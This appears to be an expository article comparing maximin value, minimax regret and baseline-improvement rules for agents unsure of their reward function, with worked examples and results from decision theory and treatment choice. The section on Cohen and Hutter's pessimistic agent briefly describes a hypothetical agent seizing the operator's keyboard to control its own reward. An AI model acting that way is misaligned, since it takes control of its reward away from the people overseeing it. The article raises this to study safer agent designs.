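# Maximin value, minimax regret and improvement over a baseline: how cautious each makes an agent that is unsure of its reward function

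## Choosing a policy when the reward function is known only as a set

An agent that acts over many steps usually compares policies using a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Often people cannot specify that function exactly and can only supply a set of reward functions that they believe contains the right one. Maximin value, minimax regret and guaranteed improvement over a baseline are rules for choosing a policy given such a set. Under maximin value, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the agent chooses the policy whose worst result under any reward function in the set is least bad. Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, it chooses the policy that can fall least far short of the best it could have done. Under guaranteed improvement, it chooses the policy that beats a fixed alternative, such as doing nothing, by the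 largest guaranteed margin. None of the rules requires probabilities over the reward functions, and they differ a good deal in how often they let the agent act at all.

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action in each state. The return of a policy is its expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With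 $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

There is another way to write the return, and it does a lot of work later. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a policy $\pi$ by its visitation frequencies $f^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted amount of time that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then a weighted sum:

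$$V_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} f^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The policy and the transition probabilities determine the frequencies, and the reward function $R$ provides only the weights. Return is therefore linear in the reward function and also in the frequencies, which is why linear programs can solve many of these problems. To evaluate a policy under a different reward function, one keeps the frequencies and changes the weights.

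This depends on knowing the transition probabilities, whereas much of the research on robust MDPs is about problems with a known reward and uncertain transitions. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, allow both to be uncertain, using a finite set of MDPs that share states and actions but may differ in transitions and rewards. In this section, only the reward is uncertain. The agent must also choose one policy before it learns which reward function is right. If it learned this before acting, it could prepare a policy for each.

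Regan and Boutilier give several reasons why exact rewards are hard to specify. People are bad at turning preferences into precise numbers, and an MDP needs a number for every state and action. People also confuse immediate reward with long-run value, since a state can look good merely because it leads to other good states. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* therefore replaces the reward function with a set of possible reward functions, called the candidate set here, and calls the result an imprecise-reward MDP. The candidate set can come from bounds given by a designer or expert, from answers to questions, or from observed behaviour.

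Answers to questions, observed behaviour and a designer's written reward function each usually leave more than one candidate reward function. A typical question is whether the reward for some action in some state is at least $b$, and the answer only tightens a bound. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) explains that even exact knowledge of an expert's policy does not determine a unique reward function. For written reward functions, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who trains a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Reward functions that punish lava and reward functions that ignore it produce the same behaviour in training, so the designer's function is poor evidence about which of them she meant.

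The candidate set has to be bounded. Lazzati and Metelli note that behaviour alone leaves it unbounded, and that every policy then has infinite worst-case regret, which makes comparing policies by regret pointless.

The rules can be told apart in a small example with two candidate reward functions, R1 and R2, and three policies: do nothing (N), act (A), and continue present practice (H).

| Policy | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
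|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A, act | 10 | −1 |
| H, present practice | 3 | −2 |

One MDP that gives these numbers has a single state, a discount factor of 0.9 and three actions, and each policy repeats a different action forever. Acting earns 1 per step under R1 and −0.1 under R2, while present practice earns 0.3 and −0.2. Acting is by far the best action under R1. Under R2 it does slight harm, and present practice does a little more.

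### Why not just average?

The obvious approach, maximising expected return, requires a probability for each candidate, which the table doesn't provide. If R1 has probability $p$, then A has expected return $10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$, and N has 0. (H can be ignored, because A does better under both candidates.) So the agent should choose A if $p$ is above 1/11, about 9%, and otherwise do nothing. Someone who puts R1 at 5% and someone who puts it at 15% will therefore give the agent opposite instructions.

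The policy that equal weights recommend depends on how the reward functions are listed. If the list contains eleven trivially different versions of R2 and a single R1, equal weights tell the agent to do nothing, while the worst case over the list hardly changes. Lazzati and Metelli prove something similar for continuous sets. They take a uniform prior over all reward functions with entries between −1 and 1, and measure the share of these functions that makes each deterministic policy optimal. In some MDPs two policies get different shares, so a uniform prior over reward functions can still favour one behaviour before the agent sees any evidence. They construct another set in which every deterministic policy gets an equal share, but the construction depends on the MDP, and they show that the shares may be unequal in a different environment.

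Even if the prior is sound, averaging over the candidate reward functions adds no caution. Return is linear in the reward function, so a policy's expected return over the candidates equals its return under the mean reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject expected-reward planning for their robot for this reason, since it would discard the uncertainty they had worked to estimate. With equal weights, A has a mean return of 4.5, as would a policy that returned 100 under R1 and −91 under R2, or one that returned 4.5 under both. An agent that averages is indifferent between the three.

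I don't think

 that is a fault, a defender of averaging might answer: if the prior deserves trust and return measures everything that matters, the three policies really are equally good. That is a fair reply, and Lazzati and Metelli themselves favour averaging as a compromise between optimism and excessive caution. The worst-case rules are for an agent that has no such prior, or whose designers care more about a bound on the damage than about a good average. Regan and Boutilier defend minimax regret with a bound of this kind. If the chosen policy has a worst-case regret of $\delta$, then no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$, whichever candidate turns out to be right. The price is that everything now depends on which candidates are in the set, and one far-fetched member can decide the outcome.

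### One formula with different reference values

All three rules have the same form. The agent chooses the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \big[\, V_R(\pi) - c(R) \,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the candidate set and $c(R)$ is a reference value. The reference value may change from candidate to candidate, but it is the same for every policy.

For maximin value, $c(R) = 0$, and the agent compares policies by their worst-case returns. For minimax regret, $c(R)$ is the best return that any policy could achieve under $R$. The bracket is then the negative of the regret, so maximising its smallest value over $R$ minimises the largest regret. For guaranteed improvement, $c(R)$ is the return of the baseline policy under $R$. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use this form for uncertain transitions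 and remark that including uncertain rewards is straightforward. The baseline scores 0 against itself, so the best score cannot be negative if the baseline is among the available policies.

The agent has to subtract H's return from A's under each candidate reward function before taking the minimum. Otherwise it could compare A's worst return (−1) with H's best (3) and reject A, although A beats H under both candidates.

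Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar formula while working on a practical problem. They wanted their robot to plan for the worst reward function in a sample, but found that the answer depended on where the zero of the reward scale lay. They concluded that "Rewards need a reference point" and tried three. The first gives the initial state the same value under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the behaviour that the designer's reward function produced in training. The third uses a smoothed version of the best achievable return, which makes it close to minimax regret. The training reference did best in their preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

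The reference values $c(R)$ affect the choice of policy only because the agent takes the minimum over the candidate reward functions. If it averaged over them instead, subtracting $c(R)$ would shift every policy's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Even with the minimum, a reference value that is the same for all candidates has no effect.

In the example, the best achievable return is 10 under R1 (from A) and 0 under R2 (from N). This table gives each policy's worst score after subtraction:

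| Criterion | c(R1), c(R2) | N | A | H | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | N |
| Minimax regret | 10, 0 | −10 | −1 | −7 | A |
| Improvement over N | 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | N |
| Improvement over H | 3, −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 | A |

Under maximin value the agent does nothing (N), because it might lose 1 by acting (A) and never loses anything by doing nothing. The possible gain of 10 doesn't affect this choice. Under minimax regret the agent acts, because A has the smallest worst regret, at 1. H's is 7, and N's is 10 because doing nothing could miss the gain of 10.

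Improvement over N gives the same scores as maximin value, because N returns 0 under both candidates. With H as the baseline, A is better by 7 under R1 and by 1 under R2, so the agent can switch from present practice to A with a guaranteed gain of at least 1. That guarantee is only relative to H. If R2 is right, A still returns −1, and doing nothing would have been better.

No choice of reference values could make H win, because A returns more than H under both candidates and, under each one, the subtraction lowers both policies' returns by the same amount. The comparison covers only three deterministic policies. An agent that can randomise between N and A has more options, and sometimes better ones.

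### What "conservative" means

The literature uses the word "conservative" loosely. Regan and Boutilier say that maximin value leads to conservative policies, and Lutz and colleagues describe minimax regret as less conservative. Lazzati and Metelli compare minimax regret with averaging and say that minimax regret can itself be too conservative. These claims are compatible, but they don't define a measure of conservatism.

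One measure of an agent's caution is how closely it keeps to the status quo, meaning what happens if it does not intervene or goes on doing what is done now. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers how to assign treatments from imperfect data. Under the baseline-relative rule, with no further limits on the policy, the decision-maker keeps the baseline decision for a group of people whenever the range of possible treatment effects for that group contains zero. Similarly, in the running example, the agent stays with N when N is the baseline, because the gain from A over N lies between −1 and 10, but moves away from H when H is the baseline, because the gain from A over H lies between 1 and 7. If a policy departs from the status quo only in some states, the visitation frequencies show how much time the agent spends in those states.

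The other measure is the gain forgone under candidates under which acting is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their risk-averse robot, which avoids lava that nobody told it about, would also avoid a pot of gold. In the example, the agent that follows maximin value forgoes 10 under R1, while the agent that follows minimax regret forgoes nothing under R1 but loses 1 under R2. This measure favours minimax regret, because the gain forgone under a candidate is the regret under that candidate.

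From here on, conservatism covers both measures, which can conflict. If the status quo is present practice, H, an agent that follows maximin value abandons it entirely and does nothing, yet it forgoes the full 10 under R1.

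## Maximin value and why it tends to keep the status quo

If the policy chosen by maximin value has a worst-case return of $v$, the agent's expected return is at least $v$ whichever candidate reward function is right, and no other policy guarantees more. This guarantee holds only if the right reward function is in the set, and a single unlucky run can still return less than $v$. In the running example, the highest guaranteed expected return is 0, and the agent secures it by doing nothing.

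The maximin criterion comes from statistics. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered an experimenter who must make a decision knowing only that the data's probability distribution belongs to a given class. One of his examples is an inspector who accepts or rejects a batch of goods after testing a sample, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. Each decision procedure has a risk under each distribution, which combines the expected loss from deciding wrongly with the cost of the observations. A minimax solution is a procedure whose largest risk is as small as possible. If return is the negative of loss, this is the maximin rule.

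Wald claimed only that a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when there is no prior distribution or the experimenter does not know it. He also studied minimax solutions because they helped him prove theorems about which procedures an experimenter can safely discard.

He also described the decision problem as a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the distribution. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is the best reply to a least favourable prior, which is a prior that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. In the running example, the least favourable priors are those that give R1 a probability of at most 1/11 (about 9%), the threshold below which averaging also favours doing nothing. A maximin agent therefore makes the same choice as an averaging agent with one of these priors, even if its designers think the two candidates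 are about equally likely.

### The argument for staying put

The usual argument that maximin keeps the status quo has two premises:

1. The status quo earns the same known return, $c$, under every candidate.
2. Every alternative earns less than $c$ under at least one candidate.

Under these conditions, the worst return of the status quo is $c$ and the worst return of any alternative is below $c$, so the agent keeps the status quo. The size of the possible gains does not affect this choice. The agent would still do nothing if A returned ten million under R1 instead of 10, or if A's loss under R2 were 0.001 instead of 1.

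The claim about alternatives easily holds when the candidate set is large. Suppose the status quo only visits state-action pairs with a known reward of 0, and the reward of every other pair lies in an interval that extends below 0. If the candidate set contains every combination of these rewards, one candidate puts them all at their lower ends. Under that candidate, any policy that spends time away from the status quo has a negative return. This candidate counts even if nobody believes it, as long as nobody has excluded it.

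The premise can fail when the agent knows something that links the rewards. Suppose the example also has a policy B that returns −1 under R1 and 10 under R2. A and B each lose under one candidate, but an agent that flips a fair coin between them has an expected return of 4.5 under both. "Every alternative" has to include randomised policies, and this one beats doing nothing under every candidate, so a maximin agent acts. Without B, randomising doesn't help, because an agent that chooses A with probability $q$ and N otherwise has an expected return of $-q$ under R2, so its best choice is $q = 0$.

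The other premise, that the status quo has the same return everywhere, is more doubtful, since people often want an agent because things may be going badly. The table below varies the returns of N and A and omits H.

| Returns of N under R1, R2 | Returns of A under R1, R2 | Worst for N | Worst for A | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10, −1 | 0 | −1 | N |
| −8, 0 | −7, −1 | −8 | −7 | A |
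| 0, −8 | 10, −9 | −8 | −9 | N |

In the middle row, doing nothing (N) returns −8 under R1 and acting (A) returns −7. A is still worse than N under R2, so the claim about alternatives holds in the sense that matters, which is that acting can do harm. But the agent acts, because its worst case is −7 if it acts and −8 if it does nothing. It would also act if A returned −6.9 under R2, giving up 6.9 there to gain 1 under R1. The tendency to keep the status quo is therefore a side effect of guarding against the candidate with the lowest returns, and whether the agent acts depends on whether acting helps under that candidate.

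The last row shows that the status quo doesn't need a constant return. N returns 0 or −8, and the agent still keeps it, because its bad case is a case in which acting would be worse. More generally, the status quo is a maximin choice whenever some candidate $R^*$ satisfies two conditions: N earns its lowest return under $R^*$, and no policy beats N under $R^*$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\min_R V_R(\pi) \;\le\; V_{R^*}(\pi) \;\le\; V_{R^*}(N) \;=\; \min_R V_R(N).$$

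The reasoning above compares returns across candidate reward functions without adjusting them, but this also requires a common zero point, which the candidates may not share.

### Why evidence may not change the choice

Maximin may not require the agent to act even when evidence about which candidate is right favours acting. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that under quite general conditions a decision-maker can ignore all the evidence and still be maximin-optimal. Savage and the economist Charles Manski had made similar observations earlier.

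They study a policy maker who decides what share of a population to expose to a new policy, where a share of 0 preserves the status quo. An unknown state $\theta$ corresponds to the candidate reward function. It determines the welfare from exposing everyone, $W(1,\theta)$, and from exposing no one, $W(0,\theta)$. Partial exposure gives the weighted average of the two. The benefit of the new policy is $U(\theta) = W(1,\theta) - W(0,\theta)$. The policy maker sees data $Y$, which are normally distributed with a mean that depends on $\theta$ and a known covariance matrix. Several states can share the same mean, so even unlimited data may not show whether the policy helps. Economists call this partial identification. A decision rule $d$ turns the data into a share $d(Y)$ between 0 and 1.

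The maximin theorem has two conditions. There must be at least one state with $U(\theta) \le 0$, and the status quo must satisfy

$$\inf_{\theta} W(0,\theta) \;=\; \inf_{\theta:\,U(\theta)\le 0} W(0,\theta).$$

In words, the status quo's worst-case welfare is the same over the states where the new policy brings no benefit as over all states. By the theorem, the rule $d(y) = 0$, which exposes no one whatever the data show, is then maximin-optimal and guarantees welfare of $\inf_\theta W(0,\theta)$. The theorem's condition is essentially the condition on $R^*$, in a problem with two options and data. It fails for N = (−8, 0) and A = (−7, −1), since the status quo does worst in the state where acting helps.

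The proof starts from the expected welfare of a rule in state $\theta$, which is $W(0,\theta) + U(\theta)\,E[d(Y)]$. In states with $U(\theta) \le 0$, the second term is zero or negative, because the expected share $E[d(Y)]$ cannot be negative. So no rule can guarantee more than the lowest value of $W(0,\theta)$ over those states. By the condition, that equals the lowest value of $W(0,\theta)$ over all states, which is what the rule that exposes no one guarantees.

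This proof does not depend on how informative the data are or require partial identification, so the result holds for both a tiny pilot and an enormous, precise study. Normally distributed data can take any value in any state, so a rule that sometimes adopts the policy will also adopt it with some probability, perhaps a minute one, when the policy is harmful. If the status quo is known to give 0 and the policy is harmful in some state, every such rule has expected welfare below 0 in that state, so its worst case is worse than that of never adopting. Where both welfare levels are unknown and can be arbitrarily bad, Montiel Olea and colleagues note that every rule is typically maximin-optimal.

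This is an old complaint. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, recounts that Savage objected to applying minimax to negative income, which amounts to maximin on returns, because a decision-maker might then ignore even "extensive" information. The objection applies less to Wald's own examples. In his treatment of hypothesis testing, a right decision has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, so the loss is already the shortfall from the best decision, and minimising the largest loss is the same as minimising the largest regret. Savage recommended minimax regret because of his objection, although Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that it has the same flaw. Montiel Olea and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but think the problem is more serious for maximin in state spaces that describe real decisions.

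Their main illustration is a policy maker deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. She has a noisy estimate of its effect in each of those countries and assumes that the effect changes by at most a constant $C$ per unit of distance between countries' characteristics. The status quo has welfare 0. Under maximin she never adopts the policy, even if the estimated gain is large in every other country.

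One could object to a rule by showing that it is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. In the running example, A does better than H under both candidates, so H is inadmissible. But Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification, every decision rule is admissible whenever there is an open set of data means for which the benefit could be positive or negative.

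To prove this, suppose rule $d'$ does at least as well as $d$ in every state. At a mean compatible with either a positive or a negative benefit, $d'$ can't expose more people to the policy on average than $d$, because it would do worse if the policy is harmful, and it can't expose fewer, because it would do worse if the policy helps. The two rules must therefore expose the same number of people on average at every such mean, and for normally distributed data this implies that they agree on almost all data. The result shows that the rule that never adopts is admissible, but it also applies to some odd rules. In an application to extrapolating local treatment effects, for example, it makes a rule admissible that adopts a policy when its estimated effect is very negative.

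Minimax regret does use the data in the country example, and the form of the rule depends on how far the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country. Call that distance $k$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard error of that country's estimate. If $k$ is below $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sigma$, about $1.25\sigma$, the only optimal rule is to adopt the policy for everyone if a weighted sum of the estimates is at least 0, and otherwise for no one. If $k$ is larger, there are infinitely many optimal rules, and none of them adopts the policy whenever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. One optimal rule uses a cutoff $\rho$. It applies the policy to no one if the most similar country's estimate is below $-\rho$, to everyone if it is above $\rho$, and to a share that rises linearly in between. Within a natural class of symmetric rules, this one randomises over the narrowest range of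 data.

Calibrating the model to an earlier empirical study gives $k$ = 18.75 and $\sigma$ = 3.9, which puts $\rho$ just under 18.75. If the estimate from the nearest country is 10, the straight-line rule exposes about 77% of the population, and another optimal rule, which follows a smooth curve, exposes about 76%. At an estimate of 18.75, the straight-line rule exposes everyone and the smooth one about 90%. The maximin rule exposes no one in either case. Both regret rules keep the largest regret to half of $k$, about 9.4, while the regret of never adopting the policy has no upper limit, because the model doesn't cap how beneficial the policy might be.

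### When caution is the aim

Designers may want an agent to refuse to act when it can't rule out harm. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) build an agent on maximin so that it will avoid failures nobody has thought to describe.

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow which actions, so it is uncertain about more than its reward function. It gives each world-model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step the agent selects world-models in descending order of weight until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across the selected world-models.

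So $\beta$ controls the size of the candidate set, and therefore how cautious the agent is. Suppose that R1 has a weight of 0.96 and R2 a weight of 0.04 in the running example. With $\beta = 0.95$, the set contains only R1, and the agent acts. With $\beta = 0.97$, it contains both, and the agent does nothing, although an averaging agent would expect a return of 9.56 from acting.

Such an agent avoids anything new, so it never finds out whether the new thing was harmless, a problem that a one-off decision-maker doesn't have. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0, the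 mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The proofs assume that the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy are in the agent's sets, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. They give no bound on how long this takes, and they say that no finite performance bounds are known for environments this general.

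The safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. It needs the set of world-models to include every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, and a program within slightly tighter limits has to be able to recognise $E$. Then the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice of action is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

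where $\mu_E$ is a particular world-model and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior weight. (Cohen and Hutter write this weight as a product of two factors.) The model $\mu_E$ matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens, after which it gives a reward of 0 forever. No observation made before $E$ can count against $\mu_E$ relative to the truth, so if $\beta$ is close enough to 1 the model probably stays in the set. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

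This is the argument for keeping the status quo, with the assumption that every unprecedented event is a disaster under some candidate. The status quo here is whatever has already happened or the mentor is willing to do, which can involve a lot of activity.

The bound requires a $\beta$ very close to 1 when $w(\mu_E)$ is small. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$, and with $\beta = 0.95$ the bound guarantees nothing unless $w(\mu_E)$ is above 0.05. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight on the true model. The weight on $\mu_E$ would rise with it, but their ratio stays fixed until $E$ happens. The theorem also gives a suitable $\beta$ for each event separately, not one $\beta$ for all events. The designers don't have to describe $E$ to the agent, but if they can't describe it at all, they can't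 work out whether their $\beta$ is high enough.

The theorem also holds whether $E$ is good or bad, so the agent avoids an unprecedented cure as well as an unprecedented catastrophe, unless the mentor takes the step first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted the same drawback when they conceded that their robot would avoid a pot of gold. Cohen and Hutter also rely on the mentor to act safely, since the guarantee covers only the actions that the agent chooses itself.

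Even so, the agent can do better than copying its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove this for a case in which the mentor flips a fair coin between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the mentor already chooses heads. They argue only informally that the agent would also outperform a human mentor in complex environments. They think people very often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit these patterns.

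Cohen and Hutter argue, again informally, that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward signal. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. The evidence fits both a world-model in which reward is whatever someone enters at the keyboard and one in which reward is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would value the takeover at no more than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter say that this does not settle the matter and that such reassuring arguments need more rigour.

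Nobody can run the agent as defined except with very simple sets of world-models, and how workable approximations would behave is an empirical question. Some evidence from much simpler agents is discouraging. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

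## Minimax regret and why it more often acts

Minimax regret charges the agent for the gains it misses, which maximin value ignores. In symbols, the regret of a policy $\pi$ under a candidate $R$ is its shortfall from the best achievable return:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi)$$

The bound that Regan and Boutilier cite in defence of minimax regret follows directly. If $\pi$ has a worst-case regret of $\delta$, then for every other policy $\pi'$ and every candidate $R$,

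$$V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi''} V_R(\pi'') - V_R(\pi) \;\le\; \delta,$$

because $\pi'$ cannot do better than the best policy. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a decision with small maximum regret as near optimal in every possible state at once, and thinks this a desirable property.

In the running example, the agent chooses A, whose largest regret is 1. Its expected regret is at most 1 under any prior, because an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them. Someone who gives R1 a probability of 5% would prefer that the agent did nothing, but she expects acting to lower the return by only 0.45. But the bound limits only the shortfall from the best achievable return. If every policy has a terrible return under some candidate reward function, so does a policy with small regret.

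### What Savage wanted from the rule

In a 1951 article, Savage complained that Wald's rule can lead people to ignore evidence. He called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and denied that anyone had ever seriously justified it. Manski quotes the article in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his 1954 book, gives an example due to the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A woman watches $n$ tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. She must then name a number $x$ between 0 and 1 as her prediction for the next toss, and she pays $(1-x)^2$ if it lands heads and $x^2$ if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, her expected payment is

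$$(x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

She can't change $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 1/4, when the coin is fair. So no prediction method can guarantee an expected payment below 1/4, and she can guarantee exactly 1/4 by always naming 1/2. Under the maximin rule, she therefore names 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row.

Someone who knew $p$ would still lose $p(1-p)$ on average. Subtracting this amount leaves her regret, $(x-p)^2$, which is the part of the loss that depends on her prediction. She minimizes her largest expected regret by predicting the observed share of heads, moved slightly towards 1/2. Her expected regret is then $1/\big(4(1+\sqrt{n})^2\big)$ for every coin, or about 0.002 after 100 tosses. If she always predicts 1/2, her regret can reach 0.25.

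Savage called the quantity "loss". He thought "regret" was too emotional, and he worried that it would lead people to assume that the decision-maker eventually finds out how much she lost. An agent that is unsure of its reward function may never learn which candidate was right, but its regret is still well defined.

### Missed gains on the same scale as losses

The agent in the running example acts because the gain of 10 that it could miss is larger than the loss of 1 that it could cause. More generally, suppose that doing nothing returns 0 under both candidates, and that acting gains $g$ under one and loses $l$ under the other. A maximin agent does nothing whenever $l$ is above zero, but a minimax regret agent that can't randomise acts whenever $g$ is larger than $l$. In the example, A's loss under R2 would have to grow from 1 to 10 before the agent stopped preferring A.

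As with maximin value, one far-fetched candidate reward function can decide the outcome under minimax regret. The agent may act only because acting is extremely good under that candidate. Minimax regret is less conservative than maximin value in cases like the running example, but it isn't protected against a badly chosen candidate set. A minimax-regret agent may also accept a large loss to avoid missing a larger gain.

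Minimax regret is sometimes the more reluctant of the two to act. In the earlier case, doing nothing returns −8 under R1 and 0 under R2, while acting returns −7 and −6.9, so a maximin agent acts. But acting has a regret of 6.9 under R2, and doing nothing has a regret of only 1 under R1, so a minimax regret agent that must choose one or the other does nothing. The rules differ here because R1 is bad whatever the agent does, and regret doesn't count the loss that the agent can't avoid.

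### Acting with probability 10/11

An agent that can randomise does slightly better than one that simply chooses A. If it chooses A with probability $q$ and N otherwise, its regret is $10(1-q)$ under R1 and $q$ under R2. Raising $q$ lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$10(1-q) = q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{10}{11}$$

The worst regret is then 10/11, or about 0.91, instead of 1. The mixture leaves out H because A does better under both candidates.

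Randomizing lowers the agent's expected return from 10 to about 9.09 under R1 and raises it from −1 to about −0.91 under R2. The guarantee holds only before the agent draws its choice. If it draws N, which happens one time in eleven, and R1 is right, it misses the whole gain of 10. In the single-state MDP behind the table, the agent can make this very rare in a single run by drawing again at every step. The expected returns stay the same because return is linear in the visitation frequencies.

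Savage's main complaint about his own rule comes from the same calculation. Suppose a person can take an even-money bet, winning 1 if some event happens and losing 1 if it doesn't. Refusing has a regret of 1 if the event happens, and betting has a regret of 1 if it doesn't, so under minimax regret she should flip a fair coin to decide. Savage's example was the event that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. His readers in 1954 would have considered a bet against this a very sound investment, but the rule takes no account of that judgement. He concluded that a categorical defence of the rule was "definitely out of the question".

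Savage did think the rule was acceptable in some circumstances, roughly when the smallest achievable worst regret is small compared with the regret that other serious options could have in states that aren't nearly incredible. He imagined defending his choice to someone who recommends another act because of long experience or a tip from a broker. Savage could answer that the most he can lose is a known small amount, and that the other person can't say the same. If the challenger pointed out that Savage's own probabilities favoured the other act, he might reply that those probabilities were too vague to act on. The rule therefore suits an agent for which the bound is small and the probabilities are shaky, but not necessarily every agent without a prior.

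Another example troubled Savage even though the bound was small. Suppose someone estimates an unknown proportion from 100,000 observations, and her regret is the squared error. The minimax-regret estimate is about 0.6% better than the observed proportion if the true value is exactly 1/2, but worse whenever the true value is more than about 0.04 away from 1/2. Most people would not give up accuracy almost everywhere for a tiny improvement in the worst case, and Savage concluded that the rule was "at best a rule of thumb". In his 1971 preface to the later edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his day.

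### Dividing a population between an old and a new treatment

Manski has been much more willing than Savage to recommend minimax regret, mainly for public policy. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who divides a population between a status quo treatment and an innovation. She knows from experience that the status quo gives mean welfare $\alpha$, but only that the innovation would give between $L$ and $U$, where $L < \alpha < U$, so either treatment might be better.

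Let $s$ be the share that receives the innovation. If the innovation is better, the planner's mistake is to have kept $1-s$ of the population on the status quo, and her regret is at most $(1-s)(U-\alpha)$. If it is worse, her regret is at most $s(\alpha-L)$. The two are equal at

$$s = \frac{U-\alpha}{U-L},$$

which is the minimax-regret share. With $\alpha = 0$, $U = 10$ and $L = -1$, it is 10/11 again.

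*Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) proves, under a mild continuity condition, that the minimax-regret share $s$ of people given the innovation lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever there are two treatments and each is better in some state. As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, the largest regret from giving the innovation to too many people rises continuously from zero, and the largest regret from giving it to too few falls continuously to zero. The two curves cross exactly once, between 0 and 1.

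In his numerical example, a school district can keep its present middle-school curriculum (the status quo) or add a preparatory programme in the summer before high school (the innovation). Welfare is the mean number of high-school grades that students complete in four years. It is 2.7 under the status quo and could be anything from 0 to 4 with the programme. Under minimax regret, the district assigns (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of students to the programme. Under maximin value it assigns none, because the programme's worst case is 0 and the status quo guarantees 2.7.

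The split lowers the largest regret to about 0.88 grades, from 1.3 if nobody gets the programme and 2.7 if everybody does. It also lowers the worst-case mean completion, to about 1.8 grades. If the district had to treat all its students alike, a planner using minimax regret would also keep the present curriculum, because 1.3 is less than 2.7. So minimax regret leads to some action here only because the planner can give the programme to some students and not others.

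Manski then lets the planner repeat the calculation for each new cohort, using what she has learned from earlier ones. In his scenario, 90% of the students who took the programme complete a grade in the first year after it. The mean number of grades completed must therefore lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and later years narrow the range. The last column below applies the maximin rule to the same bounds.

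| Cohort | Possible mean grades with the programme | Minimax-regret share | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% | 100% |

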